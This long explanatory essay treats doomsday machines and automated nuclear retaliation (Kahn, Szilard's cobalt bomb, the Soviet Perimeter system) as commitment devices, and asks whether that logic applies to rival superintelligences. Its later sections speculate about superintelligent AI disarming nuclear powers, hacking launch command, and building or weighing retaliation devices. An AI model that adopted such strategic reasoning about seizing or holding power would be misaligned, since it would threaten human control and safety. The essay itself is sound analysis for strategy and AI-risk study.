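# Doomsday machines and automated retaliation as commitment devices between superintelligences

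## Deterrence and the two ways a promised retaliation can fail

Automated retaliation occurs when preset conditions are met, with no decision to strike at the time. The device fires when its sensors detect an attack or when an expected signal stops arriving. A doomsday machine is a form of automated retaliation that destroys everyone, including its owner. The American strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous in 1960 as a thought experiment about how far the logic of nuclear threats could be pushed. Both are commitment devices, which remove or penalise their owner's later options so that others believe what the owner will do. The usual example is a general who burns the bridge behind his own troops so that they cannot retreat.

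Strategists developed these ideas for states with nuclear weapons. Little has been written on the newer question of whether the ideas also apply to superintelligences, which are AI systems far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and weapons research. Most of what anyone can say about that question starts from Cold War arguments about deterrence.

Deterring a rival means influencing its choices by influencing what it expects one to do. This is roughly the definition in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960. Schelling thought a theory of deterrence would be a theory of the "skillful nonuse of military forces", because a threat succeeds only if nobody has to carry it out. In the nuclear case, the threat is meant to deter a first strike, which is an attack intended to disarm a rival. A second strike is the retaliation the victim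 can still deliver afterwards. The threat's credibility is how likely the rival thinks the victim is to carry it out.

### The game in two moves

A two-player game captures the core of the problem. The rival first chooses whether to attack. If it attacks, the victim chooses whether to retaliate. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | Rival's payoff | Victim's payoff |
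|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −110 |

The rival gains something by attacking if the victim does not retaliate, but suffers a catastrophe if it does. By the time the victim can retaliate, it has lost nearly everything. Retaliating would recover none of this and would leave the victim slightly worse off, because it would cause fallout, might provoke another round of strikes, and would end any hope of a negotiated settlement.

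Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last move. At that point the victim gets −100 if it does not retaliate and −110 if it does, so it does not retaliate. The rival can predict this, so it compares 0 for staying at peace with +10 for attacking, and attacks. A promise to retaliate changes nothing, because the rival knows the victim will still face the same choice after an attack.

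Suppose the victim plans to retaliate if attacked and the rival plans to keep the peace. Neither can do better by changing its own plan alone, since the victim loses nothing by holding a threat that nobody tests, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome. But it rests on a threat the victim would not carry out if attacked. It therefore fails subgame perfection, a stricter test that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, which requires every plan to remain the best choice at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) credits Schelling's work on credible commitments with inspiring Selten's test.

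Suppose the victim gives up its choice before the rival moves, so that an attack brings retaliation whatever the victim wants by then. The rival now gets 0 from peace and −100 from attacking, so it stays at peace. By removing one of its own options, the victim ends with 0 instead of −100. The Academy describes a similar territorial dispute, in which one country commits itself to mobilise its army if and only if the other does, and neither army moves. A high enough chance of retaliation has the same effect as certainty.

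All of this depends on the −110, which is sometimes wrong. A second strike might be worth delivering if it destroyed weapons the rival was about to use next. People also fight for reasons that a table of consequences leaves out. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling remarks that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had spent the night checking whether it was the right policy. Schelling thinks threats to defend the homeland are more or less naturally credible, while threats to go to war for someone else's territory have to be made credible.

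Nuclear weapons make that distinction less clear, though. Suppose the rival destroys the victim's missile fields but spares its cities. The victim's loss is then perhaps −40, and if it retaliated, the rival would fire everything it has held back at those cities. A more restrained first strike therefore leaves the victim with more to lose and less reason to retaliate.

### Unable to retaliate

The game rests on the assumption that the victim can still strike back after an attack. Many Western commentators in the late 1950s assumed the same. They reasoned that because both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, each could ruin the other, so neither would attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, thought this was badly wrong. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," wrote Wohlstetter (1959),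 in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Deterrence therefore depends on the weapons that would survive an attack, not on how many a country owns beforehand.

One of the people Wohlstetter criticized was the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even ten thousand Soviet missiles would not make it sane to attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if each bomber were at a separate base, in a shelter strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving an attack by ten thousand missiles would be on the order of one in a million.

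He then listed six hurdles, all of which a second-strike force must clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, year after year. It must survive the attack. Someone must decide to retaliate and get the order to the forces. The forces must have the range to reach the enemy, must penetrate its defences, and must destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If a force has a four-in-five chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, and the chances are independent, it clears all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

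The most important hurdle for automated retaliation is making the decision to retaliate and communicating it. An attacker can prevent retaliation even if some missiles survive, by destroying or cutting off those who could order it. Strategists call this decapitation. Wohlstetter saw that the problem was worst for the forces most likely to survive an attack. Submarines and airborne bombers survive by moving and hiding, so they depend on long-distance communications that an enemy can jam and command centres that it can bomb.

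Besides failing to deter, vulnerable weapons can give both sides a reason to strike first. Wohlstetter compared two sides that could each disarm the other by shooting first to gunfighters in a western, whose only reasonable hope of surviving is to shoot first. The surprising conclusion, which the Academy also draws from Schelling, is that a country trying to prevent war should protect its weapons before its population.

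Wohlstetter's figures describe the bombers and missiles of his day, so they have dated more than his six hurdles. Within a decade, missile submarines and hardened silos had made a disarming strike between the superpowers far harder, as he had expected it would be if governments worked at it. He thought a second strike was possible, but that owning the bomb did not by itself guarantee the ability to launch one.

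### Unwilling to retaliate

Even if the missiles are intact and the commander is alive and able to send the launch order, the commander may gain nothing by sending it.

Schelling's answer was that there is often nothing to gain from carrying out a threat, and that this distinguishes a threat from a warning. Someone who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. Someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides never wants to perform it, but he has a reason to bind himself to it beforehand, because if the threat works he never has to act. Once the threat has failed, Schelling wrote, its deterrent value is zero and "only the commitment exists to motivate fulfillment." Both sides would then be glad to see the commitment undone, and the rival knows this too.

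Freedom of choice is usually an asset, but it works against someone making a threat. In Schelling's illustration, a man carrying explosives that any assault will set off deters attackers better than a man who holds the trigger himself, because the second man might decide not to use it. Schelling therefore advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat, since a rival who sees a loophole will expect the threatener to use it.

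Governments find it hard to make such a threat believable. Schelling doubted that the United States could persuade Moscow that it would destroy the world over a broken rule, even if it wanted to. The Soviet leaders would expect Washington to reconsider and find a way to give them "one more chance." Denying this would not help, so the government would have to put itself in a position where it had to react, or where not reacting would be even worse for it.

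Inability and unwillingness to retaliate thus call for different remedies. More submarines do not help if the president would not give the order, and a president's willingness to retaliate does not deter a rival that can destroy the missiles first. Ability is also easier for a rival to assess, because it can count silos and track ships, though imperfectly, but has to guess whether a president would order retaliation after an attack.

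### Why the question arises for superintelligences

For about sixty years the large nuclear powers have mostly trusted that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. Advanced AI has reopened that question because it could greatly speed up weapons research. A state or an AI system that fits decades of work on sensors, drones and missile defence into a few years might find a way to disarm a rival whose forces were designed for slower technological change.

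*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes the argument most relevant to automated retaliation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans but falls short of superintelligence. The paper argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the first country to build AGI will not rule the world, because it still cannot dictate terms to a rival able to destroy it. It also argues that if AGI lets one power disable another's arsenal, the danger is grave whoever wins the race, because states that see this coming will act recklessly to keep their second-strike capability.

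Goldstein and Salib do not claim to know which case is the real one. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligent systems would locate a rival's weapons with new sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib give reasons to doubt this. Nuclear weapons are old and simple, and nobody can hack directly into a weapon that is not on a network. Submarines have a lot of ocean to hide in, and physics limits how far away their engines can be detected through churning water. Goldstein and Salib worry more about command, because an AI might break into the systems that carry launch orders. In the United States, as far as the public knows, one person holds the authority to launch. If the president is killed, the country may be unable to respond until someone establishes who is in charge.

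Goldstein and Salib expect that states that took this seriously might spread launch authority more widely or turn to automated retaliation, commonly called "dead hand" systems. A weak state might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place and harm its enemies through the climatic effects, which no missile defence could stop. That threat is close to a doomsday machine. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

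It is uncertain how much advanced AI threatens existing nuclear forces. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the newest American missile submarines would face detection methods that their planners did not expect within the boats' working lives. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and even a century of research might not make submarines easy to find. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026),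 Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. That paper suggests that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them.

Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, so the problem exists whether or not the dispute is settled. Similarly, Horowitz (2026) writes in the *Texas National Security Review* that the less confident nuclear states are in their second strike, the more likely they seem to be to build AI into their forces in ways that speed up escalation.

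These authors mostly have in mind states that own powerful AI, but the two-move game also applies well to rival superintelligences. It requires only two parties, an order of moves, and a victim that decides by looking at what it can still gain. A superintelligence may fit that last description better than an angry human does. Wohlstetter's problem could get worse, because a retaliatory force that was safe from everything a rival could do last year may not be safe from what the rival has invented since, and neither side can see into the other's laboratories.

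### What an automatic device would fix

Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), describe "automatic fulfillment" as the extreme way of binding oneself. The owner sets up a system that retaliates by itself and that nobody can stop once it is active, and shows the rival that this is so. In the two-move game, the victim has then made its second move before the rival makes the first, so nobody chooses between −100 and −110 after an attack. If the rival believes in the device, the victim's possible unwillingness to retaliate no longer weakens deterrence.

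An automated device may also remove the risk of decapitation, since it needs no living commander. But a first strike could still destroy the weapons, so both the device and the weapons it fires must survive that strike. Automation also removes the person who might notice that the apparent attack was a sensor fault.

For states, then, automation promises retaliation even if the commander is unwilling to order it or has been killed. It is less clear that a superintelligence has either problem. If it runs in many places at once, there may be no single commander to kill. It may also have no reluctance to overcome if it can decide its future choices in advance.

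## Kahn's doomsday machine and the cobalt bomb

Any device for automated retaliation has a firing rule, which is the set of conditions under which it fires, and a payload, which is what it does when it fires and to whom. Herman Kahn's doomsday machine is mainly an idea about the firing rule, and he gave few technical details of the payload. Ten years earlier, the physicist Leo Szilard had described on the radio a payload that would suit Kahn's machine.

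### The machine

In *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, an abridged reprint from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn (2014) imagines a device that costs about $10 billion and whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its builders protect it from attack, perhaps by putting it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer. Reliable communication lines link the computer to hundreds of sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer triggers the device.

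Kahn did not say why he set the threshold at five bombs. A threshold above one would keep a single accident from ending the world, but a rival would also know that the first four bombs would not trigger the machine.

Kahn thought the Doomsday Machine would seem to be the ideal "Type I" deterrent, barring problems such as coding errors. "Type I" was his term for deterrence of a direct attack on the United States. If the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered an attack, he and his population would die, regardless of what anyone in Washington wanted by then. Kahn also sketched a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", which would punish lesser offences from a published list. He called all these devices idealised, almost caricatures, and said he was using them to clarify the strategic thinking of the day.

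### Six features of a good deterrent

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. *Herman Kahn* (2010), John Wohlstetter's compendium of Kahn's writing on nuclear strategy, includes the list. (John Wohlstetter is not the Albert Wohlstetter who wrote about second strikes.) The scores below follow from Kahn's description of the machine.

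| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Very high | An attacker's whole population dies, along with everyone else. |
| Inexorable | Very high | Nobody can call it off, and the attacker cannot reach it. |
| Persuasive | High | The rule is simple enough for any rival to understand, if the rival believes the machine exists. |
| Cheap | High | $10 billion was about a fifth of one year's American military spending. |
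| Non-accident-prone | High on paper | It does not depend on nervous commanders, but it does depend on sensors and code. |
| Controllable | Fails | Once the conditions are met, no one can intervene. |

The score for accidents is the most doubtful. Kahn counted a low probability of accidents and miscalculations among the machine's strengths, but he had already excluded coding errors, which a machine with no human involved has no way to catch.

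The machine also shows that two of the features, inexorability and controllability, conflict. Nobody can stop the machine, which makes it both inexorable and uncontrollable. A designer can restore some control, for instance by letting the president switch the machine off, but then a rival can hope that the president will do so.

### Why Kahn rejected it

Kahn thought the machine would make deterrence as likely to work as anything could, but he still called it "totally unsatisfactory" because of what would happen if deterrence failed. The machine would kill too many people and kill them too automatically, with no chance for a human to make the final decision. Giving the trigger to political leaders instead of a computer would not help enough. Kahn doubted that any government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

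Kahn believed that the United States and NATO would reluctantly accept a remote possibility of one or two hundred million immediate deaths if deterrence failed. The world then had about three billion people, so a doomsday machine that failed to deter would kill 15 to 30 times as many. To break even on expected deaths, the machine would have to make failure 15 to 30 times less likely. If ordinary forces carried a 3 per cent chance of all-out war over some period, the machine would have to reduce that to between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. The calculation gives no extra weight to human extinction, which would also prevent all later generations from existing.

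Kahn expected governments to prefer "lower quality" systems that deterred less and killed fewer people when they failed. He thought that most decision-makers, if they had to choose, would accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodation to the point of surrender, rather than buy a doomsday machine. He also objected on behalf of the perhaps two-thirds of the world's inhabitants who, he wrote, did not see the Cold War as their quarrel but felt that the world was theirs too. The machine could also provoke the rival it was meant to restrain, since many people would regard building one as the most provocative act short of an attack.

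People often forget that Kahn considered the doomsday machine and then rejected it, as the Linda Hall Library notes in its short biography. A few years after his book appeared, The New York Review of Books described his public image as "Our Lord of the Doomsday Machine". Stanley Kubrick, who had talked with him about the machine, put one in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. According to the editor's introduction to the 2014 reprint, Kahn invented the machine to dramatise the view, orthodox by 1960, that any nuclear war would be total, automatic and unstoppable. Kahn thought that view was wrong and wanted options between surrender and the end of the world.

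Kahn was also fairly sure that neither superpower would build a doomsday machine. Both had too much to lose, senior officers thought the device looked unprofessional, and a $10 billion project would not survive a budget review. Only some scientists and engineers seemed drawn to it, and he thought they cared too much about maximising deterrence. He was less confident about future powers that might be rich and technically able but desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything.

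Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the president, was less reassured. In his foreword to the 1960 *Daedalus* special issue *Arms Control*, which included an essay by Kahn, he wrote that although doomsday machines might seem far-fetched, engineers could now build almost any weapon they could conceive of, and the logic of the arms race seemed to require that they build it.

Kahn's prediction has held for the superpowers as far as anyone knows, but not all of his reasons for it apply to superintelligences. A superintelligence may not need anyone to approve its spending, and it may not feel the repugnance that Kahn saw in officials. Depending on its goals, it might be content with the existing order or want to overturn it. Kahn's objection to the consequences of failure is more applicable, because it holds for any owner that values something the machine would destroy.

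### The Homicide Pact Machine

Kahn described another device that he thought was more dangerous because people might accept it. In what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, a failure of deterrence automatically destroys both opponents, but not everyone else. Kahn summed it up as "We destroy the enemy and the enemy destroys us." Neither side buys forces that could destroy the other's weapons and so protect its own society, because that would spoil the arrangement. John Wohlstetter's compendium describes the machine as destroying the world, but Kahn wrote that humanitarians and neutrals should prefer it because it destroys only the two sides.

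Kahn suspected that officials preferred a homicide pact to a doomsday machine mainly because of who would do the killing. They found it bizarre to be killed by their own equipment, as the owners of a doomsday machine would be, rather than by the enemy, as under a homicide pact. Kahn thought the pact had many of the machine's drawbacks in a milder form, including the lack of any option once deterrence had failed. Almost everyone rejected the doomsday machine on sight, so it was unlikely to do any harm. Kahn wrote that the homicide pact was so dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

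Kahn's judgement is open to dispute. Within a few years American officials were describing something close to the pact as assured destruction, and many strategists came to believe it kept the peace because neither side could hope to protect itself. But the policy never became fully automatic, because American presidents kept the power to decide whether to retaliate. Kahn's objection is strongest against systems that leave nobody with that power.

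### Szilard's bomb

In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built. On 26 February NBC broadcast a discussion of it on the University of Chicago Round Table, a radio programme. The speakers were the physicists Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz and Leo Szilard and the chemist Harrison Brown. Szilard had helped persuade the American government to begin atomic research in 1939. The university published the transcript as a pamphlet, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950).

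Bethe and Seitz discussed the hydrogen bomb as a weapon against cities. Bethe said that a bomb a thousand times as powerful as existing ones would have ten times the radius of blast damage, enough to destroy greater New York. Seitz added that people twenty miles away would suffer severe flash burns. Bethe also warned that hydrogen bombs would create radioactive carbon in the air that would last for thousands of years, and that enough bombs might make life impossible.

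Szilard agreed, but said this would take very many ordinary hydrogen bombs. He had in mind a bomb deliberately altered to produce far more dangerous fallout, which would circle the Earth as dust and settle everywhere over several years. He had calculated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, the bomb's fuel, would be enough to kill everyone. He named cobalt, as an example, only in a note he added when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (1950) printed the broadcast in April. The weapon has been known as the cobalt bomb ever since. In the note, he also acknowledged that much more fuel might be needed. He thought a country like the United States could accumulate even 10,000 tons over ten years without much strain, though the other raw material might run short.

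Szilard was warning against such a weapon, and he thought it mattered because of the threat it made possible. If the United States were about to win a long war against Russia, the Russians could threaten to detonate their bombs and kill everybody if the Americans came any farther. Szilard did not think the Americans could go on, so Russia would be "invincible", and the United States could make itself invincible in the same way. Brown asked whether any nation would really kill all people on Earth rather than accept defeat. Szilard did not know, but he asked who would risk ignoring the threat.

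That exchange is about credibility, and Szilard's answer relies on the rival's caution. If carrying out a threat would kill everyone, even a small chance of it may be too dangerous to test. But a government that expects its opponent to back down at the last moment could keep advancing. Kahn's computer prevents this by taking the final decision away from the government making the threat. The two threats also had different purposes, since Szilard's was meant to stop an enemy from winning a war already under way and Kahn's was meant to prevent the first strike.

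### Could anyone build it?

Within days, David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the four speakers as "oracles of annihilation." He said they were spreading hopelessness and perhaps giving the Russians ideas. Szilard replied in a letter to the *New York Herald Tribune* that Lilienthal had called the statements frightening but not untrue. He wrote that if a house is on fire, one should not keep it secret for fear of scaring the occupants.

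Other physicists did question the substance. According to Time magazine, they pointed out that nobody knew exactly how much continued radiation would kill a person, that a cloud spread across a continent would become too dilute to do much harm, and that killing the whole world would take an improbably large amount of material. Robert Bacher, a physicist who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science, 1950) that some public statements about the bomb described things that were physically possible but too improbable to deserve serious consideration at the time.

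James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, then checked the idea in more detail and published his results in the *Bulletin* in October 1950. According to a newspaper account, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, Arnold thought it might be possible to make a bomb that came close to killing everyone, though it would take perhaps five or ten years and cost at least $4 billion to $40 billion. He doubted that it would kill every last person, and he saw no immediate danger of anyone attempting it because the burden was so great. Even so, he found it ominous that existing technology could come so close to a workable method of self-destruction.

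Arnold's findings suggest that the weapon is physically plausible and within a superpower's means, but that it would kill nearly everyone rather than everyone, as Szilard had claimed. Kahn's estimate of $10 billion falls within Arnold's range. The high price mattered to both men because it meant that no government could build such a weapon casually. But price may have been little protection. Soon after Kahn's book came out, Time reported that the physicist W. H. Clark believed both superpowers could already build bombs close to doomsday scale, and that these would be disturbingly cheap and simple. There is no firm evidence that anyone has built a cobalt bomb.

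### A doomsday machine by accident

Daniel Ellsberg worked with Kahn at RAND and drafted nuclear war plans for the Pentagon before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. He argued that the superpowers had acquired a doomsday machine anyway, without intending to. *Omnicide*, an excerpt from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, bases this claim on nuclear winter. Burning cities would send smoke into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The smoke would block sunlight for a decade or more and destroy harvests worldwide, and nearly everyone would starve within a year or two. Ellsberg conceded that some people would probably survive.

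In 1982 he had asked Edward Teller, a leading figure in developing the hydrogen bomb, how many people such weapons could kill. Teller answered emphatically that they could kill no more than a quarter of humanity. The first papers on nuclear winter appeared a year later.

Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock and colleagues, who had predicted severe cooling from a war of that size, replied that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. Most of the dispute is about how much of a modern city would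 burn, how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise. A US National Academies report in 2025 found large uncertainties at every stage from explosions to failed harvests. The Los Alamos result does not show what a much larger war would do, so Ellsberg's claim remains possible but unproven.

Even if Ellsberg was right about the climate, the arsenals meet only half of the definition of a doomsday machine, because they have the payload but people would still decide whether to launch. Ellsberg knew this and described a system of people, machines, plans and training that might bring about global destruction in a crisis or after a false warning. Even a payload that threatens everyone adds nothing to deterrence if nobody knows about the threat. If the arsenals of the early 1960s could have caused a nuclear winter, neither government knew it, so the prospect could not have restrained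 either.

### Killing everyone or only the attacker

On the Round Table, Brown asked whether a country could use radioactivity to kill its enemy's population without killing its own. Szilard answered that this would take far fewer bombs, but the material would have to reach the enemy's territory, and nobody could yet tell whether the winds would carry it there. Brown drew the "ironical conclusion" that killing everyone was easier than killing only some people, and Szilard agreed.

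The main practical advantage of a universal payload is that it can be detonated on its owner's territory. An aimed payload has to cross an ocean, get through the enemy's defences and destroy its targets, which are among the hurdles that Albert Wohlstetter listed for a second strike. A universal payload also works without identifying the attacker. Kahn's computer only has to count explosions, while a device with an aimed payload could punish the wrong country after an anonymous attack.

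However, a universal payload does not punish the attacker much more severely than an aimed one, which would also destroy the attacker if it got through. In the two-move game from the previous section, the rival gains 10 from an attack that goes unanswered and loses 100 if the victim retaliates. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, an attack is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, on average. That is negative whenever *p* is above about 9 per cent. If a second-strike force has a one-in-three chance of getting through, an attack is worth about −27. A doomsday machine might raise *p* almost to 1, but with these invented payoffs the rival would already be deterred. The extra reliability matters only if the rival expects to gain far more from attacking, or thinks it can stop nearly all of an aimed payload.

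That reliability has serious drawbacks for the owner. In the same game, aimed retaliation lowers the victim's payoff from −100 to −110, a small enough loss that an angry government might accept it. Universal retaliation also kills the victim's own survivors and everyone in allied and neutral countries, so the payoff might fall to −1,000. A government that still had a choice would almost certainly refuse, and its rival would know that. A universal payload therefore needs an automatic firing rule much more than an aimed one does. It also gives every bystander a much stronger reason to find and disable the machine than an aimed payload does.

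Fallout and famine kill people, but software does not need food, and its owners can shield or relocate the hardware it runs on. A cobalt bomb would therefore deter a superintelligence only if the superintelligence cared about humans or still depended on them to keep its power stations and factories running. Otherwise the payload would have to destroy the rival's computers or something else the rival valued. If the rival had copies in many places, they would have to be located before a payload could be aimed at them.

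## Perimeter and other real arrangements for retaliation after a decapitating strike

Kahn expected neither superpower to build a doomsday machine, and as far as anyone knows neither did. But in the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for retaliating after its leaders had been killed. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand, and Russia still operates it. It uses the country's ordinary nuclear forces, aimed at the attacker. Accounts differ on what happens in a bunker in the last minutes before launch, and therefore on whether the retaliation is automated.

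### Planning to absorb the first strike

The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War arms race, traces Perimeter to the late 1970s. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), he said Soviet leaders came to fear decapitation while NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe.

The strategy behind the system is about ten years older. A government commission in the late 1960s recommended that the Soviet Union ride out an attack and retaliate afterwards, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) by Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars stood too close to home to give the leadership time to launch before the first warheads landed. Planners also did not need many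 weapons to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But a small surviving force is enough only if someone can order it to fire, which was one of Albert Wohlstetter's hurdles.

### From alarm to launch

In peacetime, Podvig writes, Soviet combat systems are physically incapable of executing a launch order. Retaliation after decapitation has to go through six stages.

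1. The early-warning system raises an alarm. The duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call that probably includes the national leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agree, they send a preliminary command from their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". This launches nothing. It opens the channels through which a launch order could travel, and it authorises at least one reserve command post to issue that order under certain conditions.
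3. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory. If the leaders are still alive, they can order retaliation or decide against it.
4. If the leaders are silent, the reserve post has to establish that nuclear weapons have exploded and that it has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
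5. The reserve post issues the launch order.
6. Command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, fly over the country and broadcast the order. Surviving silo missiles then launch without their crews going through the usual procedures. Later versions of the system also reach mobile launchers, submarines and bombers.

*Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) uses the name Perimeter only for the command missiles, one of several ways to deliver an order. Most other writers use it for the whole sequence. This difference explains some of the confusion about whether Perimeter is automatic, because a command missile can launch other missiles with no crew involved, even though a person ordered the command missile to be launched.

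Kahn's computer needed only five explosions to fire. The Soviet rule requires explosions, silence from the leadership and an earlier decision by that leadership. The Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but no outsider can check whether they succeeded.

The need for an earlier decision also limits Perimeter as a commitment device, because it guards against decapitation but does little about leaders' unwillingness to retaliate. Soviet leaders who survived could still hold back, and Podvig thinks they might have done so after a single explosion, assuming it was an accident. Leonid Brezhnev might also have held back. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites a general who watched him at an exercise in 1972. When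 asked to push a button, Brezhnev "trembled" and wanted the defence minister to assure him that it was only an exercise. If he had been too frightened to send the preliminary command in a real crisis, the reserve post would have had no authority to act.

### What the witnesses say

Most Americans first heard of the system from Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist at the Brookings Institution who had interviewed some of its designers and operators. His *New York Times* article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command missile on a test range. In flight, the command missile relayed the order to an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence had tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart,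 and seen nothing unusual.

Blair called this a doomsday machine and wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead. He also wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automated, but he did not say whether the team could refuse.

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces, helped build Perimeter. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports the account he gave the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Officials switch the system on in a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detects them, it tries to contact the country's leaders, and it moves towards retaliation only if that fails. Even then, it is not wholly automatic. In Hoffman's book, too, a few duty officers in a deep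 bunker are responsible for launching the command missiles once the conditions are met.

Podvig is the most emphatic of the four that no machine takes the final step. Replying to a reader under his post *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The post reproduces his best evidence, an internal Communist Party document from 1985. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department that oversaw the arms industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the top command would activate in a crisis. Perimeter was entering service by then, so an official in a position to know still thought the country lacked a fully automated system.

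Other testimony conflicts with this. In the early 1990s a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons officials. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviet Union had explored a trigger that would react to light, shock or radiation, but stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya report that several others said the military had deployed the automatic trigger and would activate it only in a crisis. These accounts could be compatible if engineers installed the equipment but commanders never used it in that mode. Some interviewees may also have misremembered the secret project.

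Planners also considered a timer. According to a summary of Podvig's earlier book in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), leaders would have activated the system in advance, and the command missiles would have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. The planners dropped this version because they might have been unable to stop the process. Some published accounts still include a timer. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) mentions a wait of between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt. With a timer, a broken cable could block that order and cause a launch even though the government had survived.

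The command missiles, the 1984 test and the unfulfilled 1985 proposal are well established. There is good evidence from people who worked on the system that a human crew staffed the reserve post, though their accounts differ on how much discretion the crew had. Nothing supports the popular story that the Soviet Union buried a giant cobalt bomb and connected it to Perimeter. Readers of Podvig's post asked him about such a bomb several times, and each time he said there was none.

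### The upgrade of Object 1335

The system returned to the news in September 2026, when the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, the Russian investigative group Dossier Center, and *The Sunday Times* published a joint investigation of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The bunker's official name is Object 1335. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on more than two million Russian military procurement documents that its reporters had collected from a public database.

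Between 2018 and August 2024, the Russian military ordered at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and about 600 kilometres of electric cable for the Ural bunker, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026). The complex has at least 24 underground spaces, and its main entrance and emergency exits are 2.5 kilometres apart. One former soldier said personnel could travel through the tunnels by bus. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear security expert, told Danwatch that the simplest explanation was that Russia was probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation. The Kremlin did not answer the reporters' questions.

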